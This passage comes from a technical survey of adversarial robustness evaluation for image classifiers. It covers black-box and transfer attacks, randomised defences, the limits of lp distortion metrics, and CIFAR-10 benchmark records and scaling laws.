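                  φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong, −1 if it is right
    v = average of (φ_b − mean of φ)·u_b
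    s = ‖x_t − x‖ / √t
    halve s until x_t + s·v/‖v‖ has a wrong label
    binary search between that point and x for the new x_(t+1)
```

The average $v$ estimates the direction that leads most directly away from the correct class. A step in that direction moves the image further into the mislabelled region, and the binary search then brings it back towards the original, usually to a closer point on the boundary. Estimating directions uses most of the queries, about 2,250 in the first ten rounds.

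The attack has a misclassified image at every step, so it can stop at any time and return one, and the distance from the original image shrinks with more queries. As with other minimum-norm attacks, one run per image is enough to plot the whole ASR–distortion curve.

### Success, distortion and queries

Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against attack strength, measured in iterations or queries, at a fixed perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ2. They consider a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations more resistant than one that does so after 10. The difference adds only a little computing time for a white-box attacker, but it matters more when the attacker has to query someone else's system, which may charge for queries, limit them or flag unusual activity.

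A black-box result therefore has three quantities. Let $d_i(q)$ be the smallest distortion at which an attack can defeat image $x_i$ with at most $q$ queries. The success rate is then a surface over distortion and queries:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon, q) = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{\,i : d_i(q) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Papers usually show a slice of this surface, with one quantity fixed.

| Fixed | Plotted | Example |
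|---|---|---|
| Query limit | ASR against distortion | NES at up to 20,000 queries |
| Distortion | ASR against queries | Square at 8/255 |
| Success near 100% | Distortion against queries | HopSkipJump |

Wu and colleagues use the last two slices, comparing score-based attacks at an ℓ2 distance of 3.0 ± 0.1 and decision-based attacks at a success rate of 99.5 ± 0.5%. They consider two quantities enough for attacks such as HopSkipJump, because these attacks begin with nearly full success at a large distance and only the distance changes afterwards.

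A plot of distortion against queries summarises all the images at each query count with one number, usually a mean or a median. The median distortion can fall steadily while the distortion for the hardest tenth of the images barely changes. ASR–distortion curves at, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries would show this, and the evaluator can draw all three from the same runs.

The ranking of attacks can also change as the query limit grows. Suppose that at a distortion of 8/255, attack A succeeds on 60% of images after 500 queries and 70% after 10,000, while attack B succeeds on 30% and then 90%. Attack A is the greater threat to a service that blocks users after 500 queries, and attack B is the greater threat to a service with no limit. ASR–distortion curves plotted only at 10,000 queries would not show A's advantage at 500.

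*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implemented 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack. These images also need more distortion, so a low query limit should affect the right-hand tail of the curve most and make the hardest images look more robust than they are.

The third quantity is often missing from published results. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attack, RLAB, with five others on a CIFAR-10 network.

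| Attack | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLAB | 60 | 100% |
| CG-Attack | 81.6 | 100% |
| EigenBA | 99 | 99.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 353 | 100% |
| MetaAttack | 363.2 | 100% |
| AdvFlow | 841.4 | 100% |

RLAB's average ℓ2 distortion is 1.3, but Sarkar and colleagues note that most of the earlier papers don't report an average. Without those averages, we can't tell from the table which attack is better, because an attack that is allowed to change the image more should need fewer queries.

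The query counts may not be comparable either. At each step, RLAB measures how the model reacts to noise in every 2×2 patch of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 256 such patches, so one round of measurements takes more than 60 passes through the model. The average of 60 queries probably counts a whole round as one query, while a service that charges per image would count at least 256. RLAB also trains its search policy on other images beforehand, and those queries don't appear to be in the average.

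### Randomised defences

Because a randomised defence can change its label for the same image from one pass to the next, an attack on it doesn't simply succeed or fail. It has a probability of success $\pi(x')$, the chance that the model mislabels the altered image $x'$ on a fresh pass. The accuracy curve becomes an average of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \pi(A_\varepsilon(x_i))\big).$$

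This formula applies to an attacker who gets one attempt per image. An attacker who can submit the same image $k$ times and needs only one error succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - \pi)^k$. If $\pi$ is 0.2, the probability of success is 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten, so an evaluator has to state how many attempts the curve allows.

Keeping the smallest successful distortion gives misleading results when a model's predictions vary between passes. Suppose the model mislabels an almost unchanged image on 0.5% of passes. An attack that checks the label 1,000 times at tiny distortions has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error, and would then record a distance close to zero. The evaluator should retest the final image on many new passes and count it as defeated only if the error rate exceeds a stated level, such as one half.

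Randomness also disrupts the search. A white-box attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over $n$ passes with different random draws $\omega_k$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(x, y; \omega_k).$$

In their white-box attacks on randomised models, Dong and colleagues used expected gradients, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). With this method, BIM reduced RSE's accuracy to 23.5% at 8/255.

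A score-based attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, which is much harder when the outputs are noisy. NES and SPSA query the model at $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, where $u$ is a random direction, and use the difference between the two results. Dong and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001 and used 100 directions per estimate, so each step takes 200 queries and the limit of 20,000 allows 100 steps.

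With such a small σ, even slight randomness can hide the signal. Suppose the margin differs by 0.002 between the two points, and the defence's noise shifts it by about 0.01 from one pass to the next. The noise in the difference is then about 0.014, seven times the signal. Averaging 50 passes at each point would reduce the noise to the size of the signal, but a single step would then take 10,000 queries, half the limit.

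This probably explains why NES left RSE with 79.7% accuracy. The median distance of 0.293 also suggests that the search failed, since white-box BIM needed a median of only 0.018 on the same model. NATTACK doesn't rely on such small differences. It learns a distribution of altered images that the model is likely to mislabel, and it samples much more widely around the original, which may be why noise hindered it less. Transferred examples, which need no feedback from the target, also did better than NES against RSE.

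RSE's noise may still have practical value. A service with a strict query limit would be safer if every attack had needed 50 times as many queries. But at the same limit of 20,000 queries, NES left 80% accuracy and another attack left 49%, so the 80% reflects the weakness of NES more than the robustness of RSE.

Djilani and colleagues cite a study that found random noise in a network's hidden features more effective against query attacks than noise in its input. They also cite a defence that alters the output scores to mislead score-based attacks while preserving accuracy. Such a defence could raise the score-based curve without changing the white-box and transfer curves, so anyone who tested it only with score-based attacks would overestimate its robustness.

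### Mismatched goals and norms

A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, so its success curve tends to be lower than that of an untargeted attack by the same method. If a plot compares a targeted white-box attack with an untargeted transfer attack, the white-box attacker could look weaker because its goal is harder.

The two goals often have different denominators too, as in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) excludes from its targeted tests the images that the model already misclassifies into particular wrong classes. Djilani and colleagues count every change of label as a success, even when the attack accidentally corrects a mistake. Readers have to check which rule each paper uses before comparing curves.

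ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves can't be plotted on the same distortion axis, because a size in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other. Measuring the result of an ℓ2 attack in ℓ∞ gives an upper bound on the image's minimum ℓ∞ distance, but usually a loose one, because the attack isn't designed to minimise the largest change. A fair plot needs versions of the attacks made for the same norm. Square and HopSkipJump both have ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions.

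### Choosing the substitute

The transfer curve is the hardest to interpret because it depends on two models. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same kind of training. On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues found that switching to robust substitutes raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. For BASES, an attack that uses queries to adjust how much weight it gives each of several substitutes, robust substitutes raised the success rate against the most robust models from 1.26% to 12.55%.

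An evaluator could make the same defence look strong or weak by choosing a different substitute model. Using one substitute for every defence is consistent, but it favours the defences that least resemble that substitute. The substitute must also be a different model from the target, because otherwise the attack would be white-box. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which assembled 98 undefended and 92 defended models, excludes substitutes from its targets for this reason.

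Pooling several substitutes and keeping the smallest successful distortion for each image gives a lower accuracy curve that depends less on the choice of substitute. But this curve assumes the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which takes at least a few queries to the target. A transfer curve built by searching for each image's smallest successful budget makes the same assumption. An attacker with no feedback must choose a budget in advance, and an example that transfers at 6/255 may fail to transfer at 8/255. If that attacker chooses 8/255, the right figure is the success rate of a single run at 8/255, which can be lower than the pooled success rate at that budget.

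Building the substitute can also take queries. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data, while *Explore the vulnerability* considers an attacker who lacks it and trains a substitute on the target's outputs. It allows 150,000 queries for this training on CIFAR-10, then runs BIM, FGSM and PGD on the substitute at 8/255. Spread over 10,000 images, that is 15 queries per image, far fewer than the 20,000 that Dong and colleagues allowed NES, but it is 150,000 per image if the attacker wants to alter only one.

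## What the distortion axis does and does not measure

The horizontal axis of every curve so far has been an ℓp norm, which measures how much the pixel values change but not how the change looks to a person. Two changes with the same norm can therefore look very different.

A simple example is a 32×32 image that is grey, with every value at 0.4, except for a lighter post, two pixels wide and sixteen tall, with values of 0.6. We could slide the post one pixel to the right, add a faint grain that makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker by 9/255, or erase the post. Sliding the post darkens one column of 16 pixels and lightens another, while erasing it darkens 32 pixels.

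| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post moves one pixel | 96 | 19.2 | 1.96 | 51/255 |
| Grain | 3,072 | 108.4 | 1.96 | 9/255 |
| Post disappears | 96 | 19.2 | 1.96 | 51/255 |

All three changes have the same ℓ2 size, about four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A viewer would hardly notice that the post had moved, might notice the grain, and could not miss that the post was gone. No other ℓp norm distinguishes moving the post from erasing it, because both change 96 values by 0.2.

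### What people see at equal distances

Photographs that look alike can also be far apart in ℓ2 distance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples of slightly shifted or rotated 32×32 photographs that look much like the originals. Their ℓ2 distances from the originals are at least 15.83, more than thirty times the usual budget.

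The same researchers tested the opposite error, in which a perturbation has a small norm but causes a large visible change. They attacked the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues in two ways at the same distance, one that kept the image's structural similarity to the original (SSIM, a measure of image quality) high and one that lowered it. Separate groups totaling 198 people then chose one of the ten labels for each image.

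| Images shown | Correct labels, ℓ2 distance of 6 | Correct labels, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93% | 91% |
| Attack with high SSIM | 89% | 79% |
| Attack with low SSIM | 57% | 36% |

People's accuracy differed by 43 percentage points at the same ℓ∞ distance. But the study's distances were twelve times the usual ℓ2 budget and three times the usual ℓ∞ budget, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances. The study shows that norms are unreliable, but it doesn't show that people misread CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

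*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a user study of four attacks on vision-language models, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, so an ASR–distortion curve would plot them at the same budget. Ten people each saw 40 altered images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half, the percentages rank the attacks but don't show how often a person would notice one unprompted.

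### Where success stops being an error

With a large enough distortion budget, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If the model then classifies the picture as a dog, the attack counts as a success on the curve, even though the classification is correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the distance at which this becomes possible. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to an image $x$, and let $\bot$ mean that they can't label it. The smallest class-changing perturbation of an image with correct label $y$ has size

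$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

A classifier that agrees with people on every image they can label must change its prediction by the time the budget reaches $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the smallest distortion that changes the class people assign to $x$. Its ASR curve would therefore still climb to 100%, and at each budget it would be at least as high as the share of images whose $\varepsilon^*$ lies within that budget. A defence whose curve falls below that share is too robust, because it keeps its old prediction on images that have changed class.

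Some successes beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$ are still legitimate. Tramèr and colleagues give an example where an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, while random noise of the same size leaves it looking like a cat. The curve therefore has no single cut-off past which successes stop counting. Beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$, someone has to look at the altered image to know whether the model was wrong.

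Researchers tested excessive robustness on MNIST, the only dataset on which models then withstood large perturbations. For each of 100 digits, their attack found the nearest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the digit within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Forty people labelled the results, and the attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label, regardless of any model's prediction. It succeeded on 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at 0.4, 88% changed class.

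One certified model was proven to have at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct for every change within the budget.

There is less evidence for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues point to two defences that aim for robustness at 32/255, and to earlier work that used changes of that size to interpolate between CIFAR-10 classes. They also cite the user study described above to support their claim that changes of 25/255 can "reliably fool human labelers". That claim is too strong, since the participants were still right 36% of the time. Their wrong answers may also mean that the images had become hard to read, not that their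 class had changed.

### How far apart the CIFAR-10 classes are

Another way to look for a limit is to measure the distances between images with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from every CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Both are about seven times 8/255.

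They also proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists when there is such a gap. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an image is changed by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays the same. With a gap of 0.212, $r$ is 0.106, or 27/255. Overlap between the classes therefore can't explain why defences lose so much accuracy at 8/255.

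However, the proof doesn't supply a usable classifier, because it needs the distance to every possible image of a class. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any cat in the training set. Class separation has also been a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy came from a training budget less than a fifth of what class separation suggested.

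Risse and colleagues measured the minimum distance of 0.27 on 10,000 images, and a larger set is more likely to contain a closer pair. On the same images, the minimum distances were 3.61 in ℓ2 and 130.77 in ℓ1. Halving these gives about 1.8 and 65, well above the usual budgets of 0.5 and 12.

All these figures probably overstate how far an image must move to change class, because an image can change class without becoming another image in the dataset. The low-SSIM images in the user study were 0.1 from their originals, just within the 0.106 limit in the proof. A classifier of the kind Yang and colleagues describe should therefore give these images their original labels, but people chose those labels only 36% of the time.

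### Other distances for the axis

Researchers have proposed several replacements for ℓp norms. SSIM compares two images on brightness, contrast and structure. With the exponents set to 1, the formula in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2m_1m_2 + k_1}{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + k_1} \cdot \frac{2s_1s_2 + k_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + k_2} \cdot \frac{c + k_3}{s_1s_2 + k_3},$$

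where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mean pixel values of the two images, $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations, $c$ their covariance, and each $k$ a small constant. Identical images score 1. SSIM is cheap to compute, and an attack can use its gradient.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the original and perturbed images through a pretrained network and compares their features at several layers. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes the score as a weighted sum of squared feature differences, with the weights fitted to human judgements. An attack that minimises LPIPS has to run this second network forwards and backwards at every step. The second network may also have its own adversarial examples, which would let an attacker lower the score without making the change less visible.

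CIEDE2000 is a formula for measuring how different two colours look. It gives one number per pixel, and *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) combines these numbers by taking their ℓ2 norm. This takes little more computation than an ordinary norm.

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels. It takes the most computation of the four to calculate exactly, because each colour channel of a 32×32 image has about a million pairs of pixels between which brightness could move.

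We can compute three of these distances for the image of the post. For the SSIM row, we apply the formula once to the whole image, with constants of 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045, although software usually averages SSIM over small windows. The Wasserstein row gives the brightness moved times the distance in pixels, for one colour channel and with the post in the middle of the image. To compare the original with the blank image, we first rescale the blank image to the original's total brightness.

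| Distance | Post moves | Grain | Post disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher means more similar) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| CIEDE2000 | 110 | 108 | 110 |
| Wasserstein | 6.4 | 18.1 | at least 48 |

CIEDE2000 can't distinguish the move from the erasure because it compares colours pixel by pixel and ignores position. SSIM correctly ranks the erasure as the largest change but ranks the move as worse than the grain. Only Wasserstein distance ranks the changes as a viewer would.

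That success may not carry over to photographs. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which none of the measures tested matched human perception, including ℓp norms, earth mover's distance, SSIM and the features of a deep network. Sharif and colleagues also found an SSIM of 0.89 between two photographs of different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it.

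LPIPS has stronger support. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how easily people spotted adversarial changes, across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS adds weights fitted to human judgements, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2019 result for deep features. A high correlation across kinds of attack also doesn't guarantee a good match on individual images.

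### Whether the order of attacks changes

Switching to a new distance can change the order of the attacks when they alter images in different ways. The order at each point on the axis would stay the same if the new distance only rescaled the axis by the same factor for every attack and image.

Measuring distortion by SSIM instead of ℓ∞ distance can change how attacks compare. The two attacks in the CIFAR-10 user study both produced images at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, but one was designed to produce images with a much higher SSIM. If both had the same success rate at that distance, they would tie on an ℓ∞ axis, but the high-SSIM attack would be ahead on an SSIM axis.

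Measuring distortion with LPIPS instead of ℓ∞ would favor attacks that shift the image slightly. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for adversarial changes limited to 8/255 and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. A crop can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255, so an attack based on cropping would look weak on an ℓ∞ axis but competitive on an LPIPS axis.

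LPIPS also varies between images at the same budget. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average LPIPS of 0.09 (standard deviation 0.07) at 8/255 and 0.24 (standard deviation 0.13) at 16/255. Some images at 8/255 therefore probably have a higher LPIPS than some at 16/255, so even a single attack's curve could change shape if plotted against LPIPS.

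There is less evidence for the other two distances. CIEDE2000 should mainly affect comparisons between attacks that change colour and attacks that change brightness, while Wasserstein distance should favour attacks that shift or bend the image. To test this fairly, an evaluator would have to rerun each attack so that it minimises the new distance. Rescoring images optimised for ℓ2 would only show how the attack does on a distance it wasn't designed to minimise.

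Measuring distortion in more ways doesn't necessarily make it clearer which attacks are similar. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli scored 12 attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images with four norms and eight image-quality measures. They hoped to group similar attacks so that evaluators could test fewer of them, but found few groups that were consistent across both of their networks.

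A perfect distance may be out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify a new image by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

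### The case for keeping ℓp norms

Carlini and colleagues accept that threat models based on ℓp norms are "highly limited", but defend their use because they are precise enough to support systematic work, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. They don't claim that a model robust to ℓp changes is also robust to realistic ones.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models hardened against ℓ∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations. A low ASR–distortion curve in ℓ∞ is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can rotate the image.

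A model that is weak against an ℓp attacker is also weak against a realistic attacker who can do everything the ℓp attacker can, because any adversarial example inside the ℓp budget is available to both. But some realistic attackers have less access or less control. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, for example, lost all its accuracy to a white-box attack but kept most of it under a transfer attack. An attacker who has to print a sticker can't set thousands of pixel values individually. The inference also fails at budgets large enough to change an image's true class, because a changed prediction may then not be a weakness.

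Even where the claim holds for each model separately, the models' ranking can change. Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended MNIST network with Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. They tested both on digits that had been altered within that budget and relabelled by people. The undefended network did far better, agreeing with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS. It still failed on about half of the digits, which is consistent with the claim.

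## CIFAR-10 as a testbed

Much of the evidence on attacks and defences comes from CIFAR-10, so its peculiarities could have shaped the results. Krizhevsky described the dataset in his 2009 report and named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million thumbnails that researchers at MIT and New York University gathered by searching the web for English nouns. Krizhevsky's group paid students to check which thumbnails showed the object named in the search. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

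### Why robustness researchers adopted it

MNIST was too easy a testbed, and a harder dataset such as CIFAR-10 leaves more room for one defence to do better than another. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues kept most of its accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, while their CIFAR-10 model lost almost half at about a tenth of that budget.

CIFAR-10 is also cheap, which matters because adversarial training multiplies the cost of everything. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count the cost in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes about three, because the backward pass costs about as much as two forward ones. An adversarial step with a ten-step attack takes 27:

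- 20 for the attack, whose backward passes are cheaper because they don't compute gradients for the weights
- 1 to get the model's output on the clean image for the attack
- 2 to compute the loss on the clean and altered images
- 4 for the backward pass through both

The table applies these counts to ResNet-18, a small standard network with versions for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A forward pass takes roughly 0.56 billion multiplications on a CIFAR-10 image and 1.8 billion on an ImageNet photograph. The photograph has 49 times as many values but needs only about three times as many multiplications, because the ImageNet version shrinks it early.

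| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1.28 million | 26 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| One ordinary pass through the training set (trillion multiplications) | 84 | 6,900 | 82 |
| One adversarial pass through the training set | 760 | 62,000 | 82 |
| An attack with 1,000 model passes on every test image | 5,600 | 90,000 | 16 |

One ordinary pass through ImageNet takes as much compute as nine adversarial passes through CIFAR-10. The compute needed for an attack matters for curves, since a thorough attack on the CIFAR-10 test set takes as much as seven rounds of adversarial training. On ImageNet, evaluators often reduce the compute by testing only 1,000 or 5,000 images, which increases the sampling error.

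The record holders have used the compute that CIFAR-10 saves to train bigger networks on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, counting each multiplication and its addition as two operations. That is about 80 times as many as a hundred adversarial passes through ImageNet with ResNet-18. Trying out an idea on CIFAR-10 without aiming for a record still takes little compute.

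### The standard budgets

The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing framework, credits Mądry and colleagues with establishing the ℓ∞ budget. The origins of the other two are less clear. Maini and colleagues used 0.03, 0.5 and 12 in their 2019 work on resisting attacks in all three norms at once, and later evaluations kept the last two values. None of these budgets comes from measuring how much change people can tolerate.

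Spread evenly over an image, the ℓ1 budget allows each value to change by 12/3,072, or almost exactly 1/255, and the ℓ2 budget allows 2.3/255. At this scale, even small differences in convention matter. According to RobustBench, several of its entries use 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255, so each value in an 8-bit image can move by only seven steps instead of eight.

For an undefended network, all three budgets lie far along the curve. Dong and colleagues found a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.002 on their undefended network. Changing every value by 0.002 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.11 and an ℓ1 size of 6.1, so at least half the test images must have adversarial examples within those distances. The standard ℓ2 budget is about four times as large, and the standard ℓ1 budget is about twice as large.

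On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 falls almost exactly in the middle of the curve. RobustBench lists 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, which gives an ASR of 49.5%. The ℓ1 budget of 12 suits this model much less well. Pintor and colleagues found a median ℓ1 distance of 3.04 on it, a quarter of the budget, so 12 is mainly useful for comparing defences trained to resist ℓ1 perturbations.

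As defences improve, the attack success rate at a fixed budget falls. At 8/255, attacks now defeat only about a fifth of the images that the strongest models classify correctly. The best model in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 97.00% clean accuracy and 86.06% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so attacks defeat about 11% of the images it classifies correctly. A test at that budget doesn't show how much distortion would defeat the remaining images, which are almost nine tenths of those it classifies correctly.

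### The record at 8/255

The record robust accuracy has risen by about 31 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' model. The table shows this progress through TRADES, two papers on data, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), and the newest models. Every row except the last uses RobustBench's lowest known robust accuracy, and the ASR is calculated from the clean and robust accuracies.

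| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR | Extra training images | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% | none | 36 million |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% | none | 46 million |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 37.5% | none | 46 million |
| 2019 | *Unlabeled Data* | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% | real | 36 million |
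| 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 92.23% | 66.56% | 27.8% | real | 267 million |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% | 50 million synthetic | 267 million |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 300 million synthetic | about 365 million |
| 2025 | Wu, Song and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% | 50 million synthetic | 302 million |

Progress has slowed, with robust accuracy rising by 15.5 points from 2017 to 2019 and by about the same amount over the next six years.

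Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench in April 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues measured their model's robust accuracy in their own AutoAttack run, and their paper gives it as both 74.97% and 74.94%. Their lead of about 1.3 points over Bartoldson and colleagues is roughly two standard errors if we treat the results as independent. The newer model's ASR is slightly worse because its clean accuracy is higher, so the 2025 record reflects ordinary accuracy more than resistance to attack.

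Much of the rise comes from training data. Wu, Song and colleagues list three versions of one 36-million-parameter network. Its robust accuracy was 61.51% with 1 million synthetic images, 63.38% with 100 million, and 67.31% with 20 million from a better image generator. The training recipes also differed, but image quality seems to have mattered more than quantity. In their own experiments, a transformer trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, while one trained with nine synthetic images for every real one kept 73.8%. RobustBench's column for extra data doesn't count synthetic images, so two models marked as using no extra data may have been trained on very different amounts.

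Two higher numbers don't belong in the table. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished model and reported 75.28%. The operation acts on each internal feature $a$, whose mean over the training set is $\mu$ and whose standard deviation is $\sigma$:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

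Small variations around the mean disappear, so an attacker can't exploit them. But the gradient also becomes zero inside that range, as in the earlier example of a model that rounds its input. RobustBench lists 73.10% for this model under APGD with BPDA, which replaces a blocked gradient with a usable one. The original model has 73.71%, so the apparent gain of 1.6 points has become a loss of 0.6. The same correction turned another model's gain of 1.0 points into a loss of 2.1. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy.

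*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised model that never trained on adversarial examples. The test used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with each gradient averaged over 20 passes. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from RobustBench, partly because such averaging is not always enough and partly because robust accuracy means something different when the same image can get different labels. The figure could be right, but it shouldn't count as a record until someone other than the model's designers has tested the model with an adaptive attack.

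### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone could solve the problem. They trained eight convolutional networks from the WideResNet family, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The generators' FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

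They then fitted a formula that predicts the test loss from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID. In simplified notation, their second version is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{v}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{u}.$$

The formula's first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Growing either one does not remove the third term, but better images reduce it. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, and a separate fit converts it into accuracy. The formula predicted the losses well for two generators left out of its fit.

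The most efficient way to use more computation is to increase the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate. If the computation budget doubles, the network should grow by about 39% and the dataset by about 43%. By this rule, the 2023 record model of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of training data it used. Their model had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same computation. Applying the rule with more computation produced the record of 73.71%.

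The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90% with perfect synthetic images. At 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times as many as the record model used, the predicted loss is 0.53, of which 0.48 would remain with unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

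That estimate extrapolates from the record model by a factor of nearly a billion and assumes that the architecture and training method stay the same. Wu, Song and colleagues beat the 2024 record with a different architecture, fewer parameters and a sixth as many unique synthetic images, although they trained for a long time. The fitted curve describes one way of training WideResNets, so its ceiling may not apply to other methods.

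### How people did on the attacked images

To find out whether the ceiling was real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three team members then labelled the unmodified versions.

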